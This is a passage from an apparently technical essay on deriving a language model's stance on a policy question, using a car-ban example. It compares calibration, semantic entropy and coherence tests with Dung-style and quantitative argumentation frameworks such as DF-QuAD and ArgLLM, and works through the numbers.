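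*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of when the assumption should hold. If a base model, one trained only to predict text, gives an answer 70% of the time but that answer is right only 60% of the time, it could improve its training score by shifting some probability away from the answer. Training should therefore remove the mismatch, provided the model can predict how its answers will be distributed. In more than 650 experiments with models from four families, sample frequencies were well calibrated for base models that answered directly. Models trained further to follow instructions were often overconfident. Reasoning before answering also upset calibration on mathematics, sometimes by making models underconfident, so that the most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples.

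The models that people ask about car bans have had that further training, and the leading ones reason before answering. Their sample frequencies may be calibrated on some subjects, but someone has to check this against known answers.

### Semantic entropy

A frequency needs categories, and free text doesn't come with any. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced a measure that groups answers by meaning, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further. It works in three steps:

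1. Draw several samples from the same prompt. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go together. A language model judges the entailment.
3. Estimate the probability P(c) of each cluster, and compute the entropy, −Σ P(c) log P(c).

The full version adds up the token probabilities of the texts in each cluster. A discrete version, for models whose token probabilities are unavailable, uses the share of samples in each cluster and performed about as well.

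With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 if all the samples mean the same and 1 if they divide evenly between two meanings. The car-ban samples, sorted by verdict, give

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.97

But "yes, because pollution would fall" does not entail "yes, because the proposal exempts disabled residents". If the judge compares whole answers, it forms clusters of six, three and one, and the entropy rises to about 1.30. The researcher has to decide whether different reasons should count as different answers. Judges also make mistakes. In *Detecting hallucinations*, a judge separated answers that gave a full date from answers that gave only the year. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that a language model and a human rater agreed on whether two answers meant the same thing in a little over 80% of pairs.

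Semantic entropy helps identify questions on which a model is guessing. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small model gave five answers to the same four-option question: D, A, B, D and C. The entropy of 1.92 was above a preset threshold, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which correctly answered B. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues' measure of semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the entropy of the exact wording. Semantic entropy doesn't catch errors that a model repeats consistently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured a score of only 0.58 on a test built around common misconceptions.

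Semantic entropy also doesn't show which side a stance favors, since a six-to-four split for the ban has the same entropy as a six-to-four split against it. High entropy on a factual question suggests that the model is making things up, but on the car ban it might only mean that there are good reasons on both sides.

### A policy stance has no outcome

Everything above about calibration depends on finding out which claims were true, and we never find that out for a claim like "the city should adopt the ban". If a model gives 60% to each of a hundred policy proposals, nobody can count how many were right, so the calibration error and the Brier score are undefined and there are no outcomes to fit a correction to.

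Matta and colleagues stress that calibration is a property of a method and a set of questions together. A model can be perfectly calibrated over a whole test and badly calibrated on one part of it, because overconfidence on some topics can offset underconfidence on others. A good calibration score on trivia is therefore weak evidence that a model is calibrated on the effects of transport policy, and even weaker evidence that it is calibrated on whether those effects are worth having.

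### Calibrating the factual premises

One option is to calibrate a model's probabilities for the factual claims behind a stance, instead of assigning a probability to the stance itself. For example, researchers could score the model's forecasts of whether pollution falls after a car ban against results from cities that have already introduced one. These probabilities could also serve as starting strengths in argumentation methods that grade arguments.

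This seems the best use of calibration in policy, though it has practical problems. Outcomes take years, few cities have tried any given policy, and we can't observe what the ban would have done in a city that rejects it. It also doesn't produce a stance on the policy. Suppose a well-calibrated model assigns a probability of 0.8 to a worthwhile fall in pollution and 0.3 to a serious loss of access. If nothing else matters, the ban's expected benefit exceeds its expected harm when the loss would be less than about 2.7 times as bad as the fall would be good (0.8 divided by 0.3), but we can't determine whether it is by observing outcomes.

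### Predicting the model's own later answers

Another reply is to make the probability about how the model will answer, for example that it will say yes in 40% of fresh conversations. Anyone can check this kind of forecast, for any policy question, by drawing more samples. The forecast can come from earlier samples, as in the Wilson interval, or from the model itself.

In a related test, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's own answers to a mathematics question from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted well, the model's sample frequencies also tended to be calibrated against the truth. Checking these predictions doesn't require the correct answers, so it may offer a way to guess in advance where calibration will hold.

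Extending this link to policy stances would be a mistake, because the theory behind it assumes questions with correct answers and a model trained only to predict text. For the car ban, a successful forecast would show that someone can predict what the model will say. The council needs that number for its website, but it wouldn't mean that "yes" is 40% likely to be right.

### Asking only for coherence

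Coherence is a more modest standard, which Herrmann and Levinstein also ask for, and a researcher can check it without an answer key. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should sum to 1, and a claim should never be more probable than something it implies. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to "pollution will fall" and 0.5 to "pollution will not fall". Someone who took these as fair prices for tickets that pay $1 if the claim is true would pay $1.20 for the two. Exactly one ticket would pay out, so they would lose $0.20 whatever happened. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can construct such a guaranteed loss, known as a Dutch book.

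In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used the theorem to measure incoherence. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of related stock market events and computed the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against each. This profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, though more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could raise incoherence tenfold.

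*Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) is closer to the policy case because it uses claims whose truth is unsettled. Each of its 517 claims has a negation, a more specific version and a more general one. When GPT-4o stated its confidence directly, its probabilities for a claim and its negation summed to less than 0.90 or more than 1.10 in 59% of pairs. It rated the specific version as less likely than the original only 66% of the time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning barely helped, as did a method that generates arguments for and against each claim. The second test was harsh because it counted ties as failures, and models tend to give round numbers. The models are also old, and Li and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation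 summed almost exactly to 1.

Passing such tests can mean little, because a model that says it is nearly certain of every answer will rarely give a hard question higher confidence than an easier question that forms part of it. Matta and colleagues found this error on only 4.9% of questions when they used stated confidence, because it was almost always high, and on 31% when they used sample agreement, which varied much more. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that it is unclear what a degree of belief would be in a language model, and therefore unclear why the model's numbers should follow the rules for degrees of belief. The betting argument is also weaker for stances, because a bet on "the city should adopt the ban" would never pay out.

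Incoherence is still informative, because if a model gives 0.7 to adopting the ban and 0.6 to rejecting it, neither number can be its degree of support. But coherence doesn't show that the numbers are right, since 0.4 for the ban and 0.6 against it is as coherent as 0.6 for and 0.4 against.

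## The case for accepting the arguments that survive objection

Suppose ten people speak about the car ban at a council meeting. Six object that disabled residents would lose access, and then someone points out that the proposal exempts them. If nobody has a reply, a sensible chair will drop the objection even though six people made it, because they all gave the same reason and the exemption answers it.

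*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) set out the standard theory of argumentation. On Dung's account, a rational agent's belief in a statement depends on whether the argument for it can withstand the counterarguments. Argumentation treats a model's samples in the same way.

By that standard, the six samples that raise the access objection count as one, because repeating an objection doesn't make it harder to answer. Argumentation also needs no answer key, since anyone can read an objection and a reply and judge whether the reply answers the objection. Because argumentation gives reasons for its verdict, a reader who disagrees can point to the step that seems wrong.

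### From ten samples to a verdict

Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, divide the general process of argumentation into three steps: build arguments and attacks from the source material, determine which arguments to accept, and identify their conclusions. When the material is a set of samples, the first step becomes three, for a total of five.

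1. Extract the arguments. For each sample, record the reason and the answer it supports.
2. Merge duplicates. The six samples about access become one argument, b, and the three about pollution become a. With c, the exemption, ten samples yield three arguments.
3. Identify the attacks. One argument attacks another if it contradicts the other's conclusion or denies something the other relies on.
4. Compute which arguments to accept, using a fixed rule called an argumentation semantics.
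5. Read off the stance. It is "for" if the accepted arguments favour the ban, "against" if they oppose it, and "undecided" if they do neither or both.

The fourth step is mechanical, but a person or a language model has to carry out the first three, and any mistakes they make carry through to the verdict.

In the car-ban case, a and b attack each other because they support opposite answers. Argument c, that the proposal contains an exemption, attacks b because b relies on disabled residents losing their access. But b doesn't attack c, because a worry about access is no reason to doubt that the exemption exists.

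Dung's opening example has this pattern of attacks. Two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first blames the second's government for refusing to recognise the first's. The second replies that the refusal is mutual. The first then calls the second's government terrorist, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker wins. The example also shows a limit of the approach, which accepts an unanswered accusation whether or not it is true.

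### Which arguments can stand together

An argumentation framework is a pair (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R lists which argument attacks which. The theory ignores what the arguments are about and uses only the pattern of attacks. A set of arguments S defends an argument x if S attacks every attacker of x. Dung uses this idea to define several kinds of set:

- Conflict-free: no member attacks another member or itself.
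- Admissible: conflict-free, and the set defends all its members.
- Complete: admissible, and the set contains every argument it defends.
- Grounded: the smallest complete set.
- Preferred: an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
- Stable: conflict-free, and the set attacks every argument outside it.

Sets of the last four kinds are called extensions. In the car-ban case, {a, b} is not conflict-free. {b} is conflict-free but not admissible, because c attacks b and b does not attack c. {a} is admissible, since a attacks its only attacker, but it isn't complete because it leaves out c, which nothing attacks. {a, c} is the only complete set, so it is also the grounded extension, the only preferred extension and the only stable one.

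A researcher can find the grounded extension without listing any sets. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends, and apply F repeatedly, starting from the empty set:

F(∅) = {c}

F({c}) = {a, c}

F({a, c}) = {a, c}

Argument c is accepted first because nothing attacks it. Since c attacks b, the only attacker of a, a is accepted next. The third application adds nothing, so the process stops. Since a favours the ban and the only argument against it is rejected, the verdict is yes, although the vote was six to four for no. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) uses the same iteration to make decisions with language models.

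Without the sample containing the exemption, only a and b would remain, each attacking the other. Both arguments would then have an attacker, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension would be empty. But {a} and {b} would each be admissible, which gives two preferred extensions, one for the ban and one against it. Dung illustrates this with Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he was not.

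When a rule allows several extensions, an argument is sceptically accepted if it belongs to every extension and credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one. Without c, both a and b are credulously accepted under the preferred rule, but neither is sceptically accepted. We would report that the model can defend either stance if we used credulous acceptance, but would report no stance if we used sceptical acceptance.

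Sceptical acceptance under the preferred rule can still go further than the grounded extension. Suppose the samples contain these four arguments:

- The city should ban cars and not merely charge them.
- The city should charge cars and not ban them.
- Driving won't fall, because the council will leave traffic alone.
- The city should order more buses, because fewer people will drive.

The first two arguments attack each other, both attack the third, and the third attacks the fourth. The grounded extension is empty because every argument has an attacker. But the two preferred extensions, one with the ban and one with the charge, both include ordering more buses, which a researcher who uses only the grounded extension would miss.

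### How one argument reverses the verdict

The computation doesn't check whether c is true. If the proposal contains no exemption, one false sample has overturned six samples that made a sound objection. Under voting, the false sample would have counted as only one vote in ten. This seems the most serious weakness of the method for language models, which sometimes make up details, and it comes directly from the principle that repetition doesn't count. How often a model makes a factual claim can be some evidence of whether the claim is true, and the framework discards that evidence.

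Argument c can be corrected by reading the proposal, and the framework can then add the correction as another argument, d. The table shows that the verdict does not simply return to "no". The last row of the table adds an argument e.

| Arguments | Grounded extension | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| a (pollution would fall), b (disabled residents would lose access) | empty | undecided |
| a, b, c (the proposal exempts them) | a, c | yes |
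| a, b, c, d (the proposal contains no exemption) | d | undecided |
| a, b, c, d, e (traffic would move to the ring road, so pollution wouldn't fall) | b, d, e | no |

Argument d removes c, which leaves a and b attacking each other as before. Argument b survives only when e removes a as well. Each row adds one argument to the row above, and the verdict changes each time. This sensitivity isn't a defect in itself, because people's views on a policy ought to respond to new considerations in roughly this way. But it makes the verdict depend heavily on which arguments happen to be in the samples.

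If the model mentions the exemption in 10% of its samples, a set of ten samples will omit it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the verdict will then usually be undecided. With 50 samples, the chance of missing it falls to about 0.5%, but the larger set will also contain rarer arguments, any of which might reverse the result. The result of a vote stabilizes as samples accumulate, but an argumentation verdict can keep changing until further samples stop adding arguments that affect it.

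### What the theory guarantees

Some properties hold for any finite argumentation framework, whether it is about car bans or arithmetic. They guarantee a well-defined result for a given set of arguments and attacks, but not that the set is good.

There is always exactly one grounded extension. If S is part of a larger set T, then T defends everything that S defends, so F never loses an argument as its input grows. Starting from the empty set, the results can therefore only grow or stay the same, and with n arguments they must stop growing after at most n steps. The procedure involves no choices, so two researchers who agree on the arguments and attacks will get the same answer. (The answer may be the empty set.)

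Repeating an argument doesn't change the result, because a framework contains a set of arguments and a set doesn't count duplicates. Even if the researcher forgets to merge the six access samples, the result holds as long as all six copies have the same attacks, because argument c defeats every copy and argument a survives. But each extra copy gives the researcher another chance to miss an attack. If the researcher overlooks c's attack on even one copy, that copy and argument a attack each other with nothing to break the tie, and the verdict changes from yes to undecided.

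The theory also has a property called reinstatement, by which an argument regains acceptance once other arguments defeat its attackers, as a does when c defeats b. Reinstatement is all or nothing. If the exemption covered only residents with a certain permit, it would weaken the access objection without fully answering it, but the framework has to treat b as either defeated by c or unaffected by it. Methods that give arguments numerical strengths can represent a partial answer.

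Preferred extensions always exist, though there may be several. Stable extensions may not exist at all. Consider three arguments about traffic:

- Ban cars, because a congestion charge would let the rich keep driving.
- Impose a congestion charge, because better buses alone wouldn't reduce traffic.
- Improve the buses, because a ban would cut off disabled residents.

Suppose there are three arguments, where the first attacks the second, the second attacks the third, and the third attacks the first. No single argument can defend itself, and any two conflict, so the only preferred extension is the empty set, and there is no stable extension. Dung denies that a missing stable extension must be a sign of faulty modelling. In one example about marriages among five people, two love each other and the other three form a love triangle. No stable arrangement exists for the three, so the framework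 correctly has no stable extension.

Software can go wrong when there are no stable extensions. Dvořák and Dunne point out in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity* that every argument then counts as belonging to all of them. A program that tests whether a proposal is in every stable extension would therefore return yes for "ban cars" and for the other two proposals. It should first check that at least one stable extension exists.

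None of this proves that surviving objection is the right standard for belief. Dung wrote that nobody could prove the theory correct in that sense, and supported it with examples instead. The theory reproduces several earlier systems for reasoning with incomplete information, as well as solutions from game theory. This is good evidence that it captures something general about resolving conflicts, but weaker evidence that the result describes what a particular speaker, human or machine, holds.

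### The cost of computing acceptance

The rules differ greatly in how much computation they can require. Dvořák and Dunne collect the known results, which include these:

| Rule | Is x in at least one extension? | Is x in every extension? |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Complete | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

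Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of arguments. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, the same is true of counterexamples. Sceptical acceptance under the preferred rule (Π₂ᵖ-complete) is probably harder still, because even checking a counterexample is hard. The counterexample is a preferred extension without x, and confirming that a set is preferred means ruling out every larger admissible set.

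This hardly matters for a small number of samples, because a computer can check all of the about one million subsets of twenty arguments. Identifying the attacks will probably take more computation, since twenty arguments form 380 ordered pairs and a model may have to judge each one.

There is little reason to have a language model do the fourth step as well, because a short program gets every case right. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation*, tested models on randomly generated frameworks of 6 to 25 arguments. With step-by-step instructions, GPT-4o found the exact grounded extension in 54% of cases. Two smaller models reached 95% and 97% after training on the task. Newer models may no longer make these mistakes, even without such training.

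### When "undecided" is informative

In *ArgRE* (2026), a system in which AI agents negotiate over requirements, the attacks never formed a cycle. Without a cycle, the grounded and preferred rules give the same result, so the choice between them didn't affect the outcome. Policy stances do form cycles, because any two opposite answers attack each other. The grounded rule leaves both answers undecided unless another argument breaks the cycle.

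This can make "undecided" nearly uninformative. If 99 samples oppose the ban because of access and one supports it because of pollution, the grounded extension is empty, just as it would be if the samples split evenly. Some dissent is also almost certain with enough samples. If a model gives a dissenting answer 5% of the time, 50 samples will contain at least one such answer 92% of the time. A researcher who reports "undecided" on these grounds has found only that the model's answers vary, which is the problem the researcher started with.

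The "yes" verdict on the car ban depends on treating c as a factual correction to b and not as a rival answer. If the researcher instead used the simple rule that all arguments for opposite answers attack each other, b would also attack c, because the sample containing c answered yes. Every argument would then be under attack, and the grounded extension would be empty even though the proposal contains the exemption.

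A researcher could instead count only attacks on reasons. The claim that pollution would fall is not evidence against the claim that disabled residents would lose access, or vice versa. Without c, both a and b would then be accepted. The stance would still be undecided, but for a better reason, which is that each side has a sound consideration and the samples don't settle how to weigh them. This seems the more useful report for a policy question, though the researcher has to give up the requirement that accepted arguments support compatible answers.

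One extension of Dung's framework weighs each argument by the value it promotes, such as health or access. It cancels an attack when the attacked argument promotes a higher-ranked value. If health ranks above access, a defeats b even without c. But someone has to supply the ranking, and if the researcher does, the verdict is partly the researcher's own.

Baroni and colleagues also describe a finer classification that separates two kinds of indecision. It checks whether an argument is in, out (defeated by an accepted argument) or undecided in each complete extension. When a and b attack each other without c, the complete extensions are {a}, {b} and the empty set, so a is in once, out once and undecided once. Someone could therefore consistently defend either stance. In the three-way cycle about traffic, the only complete extension is empty, so "ban cars" can only be undecided, and nobody could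 defend any of the three proposals using the available arguments. Reporting both cases as "undecided" would hide this difference, which can be found without drawing more samples.

### A system that reports the conflict

*Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) describes a working prototype of a memory system for an AI agent that serves several goals at once. The prototype uses the grounded extension to decide whether to give one answer, combine several or report a disagreement. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, instructed to look after client relationships, risk and finance respectively, each keep their own record of the same events. When a user asks a question, each copy proposes an answer from its own record and may then attack the others' proposals. To attack a proposal is to claim that it would mislead the user, which is a looser charge than saying it is false.

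A program computes the grounded extension of the resulting graph. If one proposal survives, the system selects it. If several survive, it combines them, and if none survives, it presents all the proposals along with the attacks. Sadowski and Chudziak tried four questions about an invented client who had received a 15% discount:

| Question | Attacks | Surviving proposals | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
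| Should we offer similar terms to the client's subsidiary? | 2 | risk, finance | combine |
| Was the discount a good decision? | 0 | all three | combine |
| What is our current risk exposure? | 3 | risk | select |
| How should we prepare for the quarterly review? | 6 | none | report the conflict |

On risk exposure, the risk proposal attacked the other two because they discussed trust and profit margins instead of legal and compliance risk. Nothing attacked the risk proposal, so it was the only one to survive. On the quarterly review, each proposal attacked the other two. Each could defend itself, so there were three preferred extensions, each containing one proposal. The system told the user that it could not recommend one approach without knowing which priority the team was pursuing.

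That last response is more useful than a bare "undecided" because it shows what the decision depends on. Without argument c, a report on the car ban could do the same by giving the cases for cleaner air and for access and noting that the samples contain no answer to either. With c, the system's rule would combine the two surviving arguments into the single view that the city should adopt the ban because pollution would fall, and that the exemption protects disabled residents. None of the ten samples contained that view in full.

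Like policy questions, these questions have no answer key, but the evidence is limited. Sadowski and Chudziak did not compare the system with alternatives and do not claim that it works better. They also acknowledge that, with only three proposals, simpler rules could produce the same responses. Each copy had its own goal and record, so the arguments did not come from repeatedly sampling one prompt.

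The second question in the table shows that the result depends heavily on which attacks the model makes. Sadowski and Chudziak use a very similar question, whether renewing the client's contract was a success, to illustrate a conflict that no system should hide. But when they asked whether the discount was a good decision, none of the three copies attacked another, and the system merged their assessments into one answer.

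## Grading arguments by strength

Many systems give arguments numerical strengths instead of accepting or rejecting them outright, so a reply can weaken an objection without defeating it. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026), a study of online persuasion, argues that numbers also help in comparing arguments of unequal quality, for which accept-or-reject verdicts are too coarse. Numbers may also fit people's reactions better. In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (Polberg and Hunter, 2017), people rated statements about flu vaccines on a seven-point scale, and their ratings did not reduce to accepted, rejected and undecided.

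### From base scores to strengths

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) has four parts, written ⟨A, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩:

- A is a finite set of arguments.
- R⁻ lists which argument attacks which.
- R⁺ lists which argument supports which. No pair may be in both lists.
- τ gives each argument a base score from 0 to 1, its strength before its attackers and supporters count.

A rule called a gradual semantics then computes a final strength σ for every argument, including the claim under discussion, here "the city should adopt the ban".

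One of the most popular rules is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, with engineering design and online democracy in mind. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) gives the formulas in a compact form. The first combines the strengths of several arguments on the same side:

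F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

If there are no arguments on that side, F is 0. Two attackers of strength 0.5 have a combined force of 0.75. Now let v⁻ be the combined force of the attackers of x, and v⁺ that of its supporters. Then

σ(x) = τ(x) if v⁻ = v⁺

σ(x) = τ(x) × (1 − (v⁻ − v⁺)) if v⁻ > v⁺

σ(x) = τ(x) + (1 − τ(x)) × (v⁺ − v⁻) if v⁺ > v⁻

The stronger side moves x from its base score part of the way towards 0 or 1, and the difference between the two forces determines how far x moves. Because F uses final strengths, the calculation starts with arguments that have no attackers or supporters and works towards the claim, which takes only one pass if the graph has no loops.

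Rago and colleagues illustrate this calculation with a choice between two ways of controlling the ventilation in a room. Every base score is 0.5. Two arguments support a central system, first that it saves energy and second that elderly occupants need simple settings. Three objections to the second argument cut its score from 0.5 to 0.0625, but the central system ends at about 0.77. Letting occupants control the ventilation stays at 0.5, because its one supporter and one attacker cancel out. An older algorithm, QuAD, gives the same figures here. In other cases, though, adding a single weak supporter under QuAD could raise an option with strong attackers from 0 to a fairly high value, a jump that DF-QuAD removes.

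### The car ban in numbers

Suppose the claim that the city should adopt the ban starts at a neutral 0.5. Argument a (pollution would fall) supports it with a base score of 0.6. Argument b (disabled residents would lose access) attacks it with 0.8, and argument c (the proposal exempts them) attacks b with 0.9. DF-QuAD gives

σ(b) = 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08

σ(claim) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.08) = 0.76

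Without c, b keeps its strength of 0.8 and the claim falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.40. If anything above 0.5 counts as "yes", adding c reverses the verdict, as it did under the grounded extension.

The scores can also represent a partial answer to b. If the exemption covers fewer people and c's score is only 0.5, b drops to 0.40 and the claim ends at 0.60. But the verdict is "yes" once c's score passes 0.25, because b is then weaker than a. A made-up exemption could therefore change the verdict even if the model scored it only 0.3.

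DF-QuAD gives the same results as the grounded extension when every argument about the ban has a base score of 1. The claim then scores 1 with all three arguments and 0.5 without c, which correspond to "yes" and "undecided". If someone shows that the exemption doesn't exist, the claim's score returns to 0.5. If they also show that pollution wouldn't fall, the score drops to 0.

### Having a model argue both sides

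Someone has to supply the arguments and their scores. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, have a language model do both. Their method, ArgLLM, takes a claim and works as follows:

1. Generate arguments. One prompt requests a short argument supporting the claim and another requests one attacking it. The model may decline if it finds no convincing argument. In the deeper version, each of these arguments gets its own supporter and attacker, which makes seven arguments including the claim.
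2. Score them. For each argument, the model states from 0% to 100% how confident it is that the argument makes a compelling case for or against its target. The claim starts either at 0.5 or at the model's own confidence in it.
3. Compute the claim's strength with DF-QuAD.
4. Label the claim true if its strength is above 0.5, and false otherwise.

One example tested the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. Mixtral labelled it false both when it answered directly and when it reasoned step by step. As part of an ArgLLM, Mixtral gave the supporting argument a strength of 0.85 and the attacking argument 0.70. The claim's final strength was 0.75, so it was labelled true. The formula implies that the claim's starting strength was about 0.7.

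This procedure asks the model for arguments on both sides and does not aggregate its spontaneous answers. A model that answered "no" to the car ban a thousand times out of a thousand would still be asked for an argument in favour. The result therefore measures how the model rates the two cases once it has made them, which may differ from what it tends to say. The result also depends on the size of the graph. With one supporter and one attacker, the ArgLLM might produce only a and b, and the claim would get 0.40. Only the deeper version could include argument c as a reply to b.

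If the claim's starting score is the model's own confidence in it, the model's direct answer affects the result again. If that confidence were 0.40, the claim would end at 0.71 instead of 0.76. Starting at 0.5 excludes the direct answer, so in the shallow version the label depends only on which of the two arguments scores higher.

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on claims that are true or false, including medical ones, and found it about as accurate as step-by-step reasoning. Even for these claims, they chose the 0.5 threshold because it suited the task and did not tune it. Policies have no answer key, so we can't use one to check whether 0.5 is the right threshold for them.

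The scoring prompt also causes a problem for policy questions, because it uses a single number for both how well an argument supports or refutes its target and how accurate and truthful the argument is. A score of 0.6 for "pollution would fall" could mean that the fall is doubtful, or that it is nearly certain but not worth much. These are different reasons for hesitating about the ban. *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems* (Potyka, 2018) suggests basing scores on track records. A source that has been right five times and wrong twice would get (5 + 1) / (7 + 2) ≈ 0.67, where the added numbers keep a short record from producing an extreme score. This method works for forecasts of pollution, but not for judgments about how much clean air is worth.

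### When the scores come from the samples

A researcher who wants to stay close to the model's spontaneous answers could use sample frequencies as base scores. Freedman and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, namely sampling several outputs and clustering arguments that mean the same. In the car-ban samples, a, b and c have frequencies of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Then b falls only to 0.54, and the claim gets

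0.5 × (1 − (0.54 − 0.3)) = 0.38

This restores the majority's "no". Argument c would need a score above 0.5 to change it, which is impossible when a and b account for nine of the ten samples. A correction that the model rarely generates will therefore have little effect, however good it is. Frequencies are a sensible way to describe what the model tends to say, but they are a poor measure of whether a reply answers an objection.

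Failing to merge duplicates can also change the result. Suppose the researcher returns to the scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 but forgets to merge the six samples about access. Argument c attacks every copy of b and reduces each to 0.08, but together the copies have a force of 1 − 0.92⁶ ≈ 0.39, and the claim falls from 0.76 to about 0.60. Under the grounded extension, the six copies had no effect once c had answered them, but here each keeps some force. If the three copies of a are also left unmerged, the claim rises back to 0.77.

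### The choice of formula

The main alternative to DF-QuAD is Potyka's quadratic energy model, which adds strengths instead of multiplying. For an argument x, let E be the sum of its supporters' strengths minus the sum of its attackers', and let h(E) = E² / (1 + E²). Then

σ(x) = τ(x) + (1 − τ(x)) × h(E) if E > 0

σ(x) = τ(x) − τ(x) × h(E) if E < 0

and σ(x) = τ(x) if E = 0. Potyka compares this to three physical forces: attackers push the strength towards 0, supporters push it towards 1, and something like gravity pulls it back to the base score. The result is the point where the forces balance.

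Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026), in *ArgLLM-App*, present a web version of the ArgLLM method that lets users choose between these two rules and a third, the Euler-based semantics. This also uses E, in the formula 1 − (1 − τ²) / (1 + τeᴱ). Applied to the car ban with the same base scores, the three rules give:

| | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Euler-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of b after c's attack | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
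| Claim with a, b and c | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Claim without c | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Claim with six copies of b, each under attack from c | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Every column uses the same graph and scores, but the Euler-based rule gives "no" and the others give "yes". The rules differ mainly in how much a single strong reply can weaken an argument. Under quadratic energy, even a reply of strength 1 only halves the strength of an objection that has no supporters. *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) points out that under the Euler-based rule, an argument's strength never falls below the square of its base score. Argument b therefore cannot drop below 0.64, which is above a's 0.6, so no number of replies to b could change the verdict to "yes".

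DF-QuAD seems to best match the idea that one decisive reply should defeat an objection, but it can behave oddly. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, note that one attacker of strength 1 reduces an argument without supporters to 0, whatever its base score. Adding a supporter of strength 1 then restores the full base score, even if a second attacker of strength 1 is added at the same time. Under quadratic energy, two attackers and no supporters have the same effect as 102 attackers and 100 supporters when all have strength 1, although the second debate is almost evenly balanced. Alfano and colleagues propose new formulas to address these problems, which gives researchers more rules to choose from.

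Nobody can choose between the formulas by checking which one gets more policies right, so a claim that scores 0.51 under one and 0.48 under another is best reported as undecided or with both scores.

### Guarantees and contestability

Some guarantees hold whatever the arguments are about. DF-QuAD always returns the same strengths for the same arguments, relations and scores. On a graph without loops, both DF-QuAD and quadratic energy take time proportional to the size of the graph. In 2018 it was still an open question whether quadratic energy always converges when arguments attack and support each other in a loop.

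Cavatorta and Rago (2026), in *Argumentation for Common Ground*, list further properties that DF-QuAD and quadratic energy share:

- Balance: if the attackers are stronger than the supporters, the final strength is no higher than the base score, and the reverse holds too. If the two sides match, the base score stays as it is.
- Monotonicity: raising an argument's base score, strengthening its supporters or weakening its attackers never lowers its strength.
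- Duality: swapping an argument's attackers and supporters and replacing its base score τ by 1 − τ turns its strength σ into 1 − σ.

By duality, if the claim that the city should adopt the ban gets 0.76, the claim that it should reject the ban gets 0.24. This assumes that both claims use the same arguments and scores, which a formula cannot guarantee when a model generates them anew for each claim. Only quadratic energy is strictly monotonic, meaning that adding or strengthening an attacker or supporter always changes the result. Under DF-QuAD, once one attacker has strength 1, further attackers have no effect.

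Cavatorta and Rago apply these tools to a political question with no reference answer to check against, which is what peace agreements Israelis and Palestinians could both accept. In their invented example, an Israeli wants Palestinian recognition of Israel but no halt to settlement building, and a Palestinian wants a halt but no recognition. Although they disagree on both clauses, the agreement containing both ranks second out of four in each person's graph. Counting yes and no votes on the separate clauses would not reveal this possible compromise.

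Freedman and colleagues add two properties about corrections by users. They call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if it contains an odd number. Argument c is pro because it attacks an attacker.

- Base score contestability: raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of a con argument never raises it.
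- Argument relation contestability: adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never raises it.

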